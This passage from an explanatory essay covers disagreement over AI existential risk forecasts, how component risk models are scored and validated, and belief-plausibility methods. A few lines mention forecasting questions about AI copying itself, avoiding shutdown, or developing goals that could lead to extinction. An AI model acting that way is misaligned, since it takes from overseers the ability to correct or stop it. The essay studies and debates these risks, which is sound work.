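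The 250-fold disagreement about AI catastrophe that Lohn cites comes from an "adversarial collaboration", a project in which two groups tried to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over eight weeks in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven AI experts who were concerned about the risk worked with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

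The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even these small changes didn't all come from the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

The groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%.

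Such questions narrow a gap so little for a mathematical reason. A coherent person's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts they would make after learning each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. If two coherent people agree on those likelihoods, they can't expect learning the answer to bring their forecasts closer on average. They can expect that only if they disagree about the answer, and the two groups disagreed less about the near future than about what would follow.

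| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

In a chain of premises, the two groups would nearly agree on the first. They differed on the later ones, about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

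Rosenberg and colleagues also found broader differences in outlook. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group started from the precedent of humans driving less intelligent species to extinction, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. An outlook like that affects several components at once, so an analyst may not be able to trace a gap to a single component.

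The researchers considered the questions one at a time and did not know how the answers were correlated. Several answers together might explain much more than 5%.

### Scoring the parts and the whole

Most of the project's questions will have answers by 2030, and forecasters can then score the forecasts in the usual way. A conditional component is harder to score because it can be scored only when its condition is met. Suppose the health ministry applies the revised hospital model to 200 similar groups for a year. If the four components in the main chain are right, about 120 groups will face a serious attempt, 36 will have intruders in their networks, 11 will have them in their clinical systems, and 5 will turn ambulances away. The ministry can calculate a Brier score for each component over the cases that met its condition, but the last component has only about 11 such cases, and the last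 components in a chain leading to catastrophe may have none.

Accurate component probabilities don't guarantee an accurate total. Even if the hospital model's original four numbers had all been perfectly calibrated, the model would still have left out every attack on a supplier. Dependence between components causes the same problem, as in the earlier example of a rushed AI release.

An accurate total doesn't show that the components are accurate either. A model with twice the true number of attacks and half the true cost per attack gets the yearly damage right, but it would mislead anyone deciding which of the two to reduce. The ministry therefore needs to score both the components and the total. Scoring the total is feasible with 200 hospital groups, since a 3.6% risk would produce about 7 cases in a year and a 12% risk 24.

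A single event provides far less evidence. For example, reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe is only 1.25 times as probable under the sceptics' forecast as under the concerned group's (0.9988 ÷ 0.80).

It is also unclear how much accuracy on questions about 2030 should count when judging forecasts for 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave this open. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. That is a reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress. But the sceptics in the later project already thought very capable AI was likely by 2100, so correcting their view of its capabilities would not by itself bring their estimates close to 20%.

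*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to check models of AI risk. Analysts can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but waiting for AI catastrophes to provide similar records would defeat the purpose of modelling them. Even the data on ordinary cyberattacks are poor, because sources report very different losses and rarely record whether the attackers used AI. As AI becomes a normal part of attacks, estimating what would have happened without it will also become harder.

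The paper, whose authors include Kryś, Murray and Lohn, describes several partial tests:

- Change the inputs and see whether the answer, and the ranking of the most important components, stay roughly the same.
- Test single components with controlled experiments, such as giving novices access to an AI system and a hacking task, and compare the results with the model's estimates before adding them to it.
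- Keep a list of the assumptions behind every component, with the evidence for each, and review it after events such as a new kind of attack or a much more capable AI system.
- Build several models with different structures and compare their results.

Only the experiments test a model's numbers against new observations. A stable model can be consistently wrong, and several models can agree because they share a mistake. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models may still be useful for choosing between defences, even if their estimates of total damage differ. They also point out that models covering only some scenarios give something like a lower bound. Such a bound can show that a risk is too high, but not that a system is safe.

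SaferAI's post cites nuclear power as an encouraging precedent. In 1975, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the probability of reactor accidents from their component failures. Critics attacked the estimates, and the commission rejected part of the findings in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident, also in 1979, began with such minor events. The model was useful for identifying weak points even though its totals were disputed.

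Roger doubts that the comparison applies to AI, because engineers understand how an entire power plant works. He suggests that AI companies' risk reports should focus less on such detailed analysis and more on how much real-world feedback the companies will get in time to correct their assumptions.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn separates ignorance from randomness by replacing the single probability with two numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

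Suppose someone has seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also have stars. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, the proportion among the sides they have seen. If they had seen all six sides, the three numbers would be the same.

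To get these numbers, Lohn would ask experts for the usual probability and also how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong it is that it won't. The analyst treats the rest, up to a total of 1, as ignorance. A probability of 0.25 could come from an expert who thinks catastrophe is fairly implausible (0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance) or from one who hardly knows anything about it (0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance).

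Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could even have given catastrophe the same probability, 0.0005, and differed only in how strong they thought the evidence against it was. The groups' stated reasons suggest otherwise, but nobody asked them the extra questions. According to Lohn, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the journal version of the project, supports giving more weight to such alternatives.

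The extra questions would be useful for components because the answers show which ones are mostly guesses. Suppose a chain has three steps, and for each one an expert assigns 0.2 to evidence for it, 0.3 to evidence against it and 0.5 to ignorance. If the evidence about each step is independent, the belief that all three will happen is 0.2³ = 0.008, and the plausibility is 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. Lohn's formula for turning such answers into a probability divides the evidence for a step by the total evidence for and against it. This gives 0.4 per step and 0.064 for the chain, but that single figure doesn't show how little the expert knows.

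The formula fails when the evidence is very one-sided. Someone who assigns 0.001 to evidence for, 0 to evidence against and 0.999 to ignorance would get a probability of 1. Combining experts' estimates is also difficult. In Lohn's example, two experts with no ignorance give catastrophe probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20. One standard rule treats their conflict as ignorance and gives a belief of 0.03 and a plausibility of 0.32. Another rule removes the conflict and gives 0.042 for both belief and plausibility.

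Lohn acknowledges that these methods sometimes produce paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at judging belief and plausibility than probability because they have had less practice. He aims more for clearer communication than for accuracy. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe would still have to choose a figure between 0.008 and 0.34, and the method provides no way to choose one.
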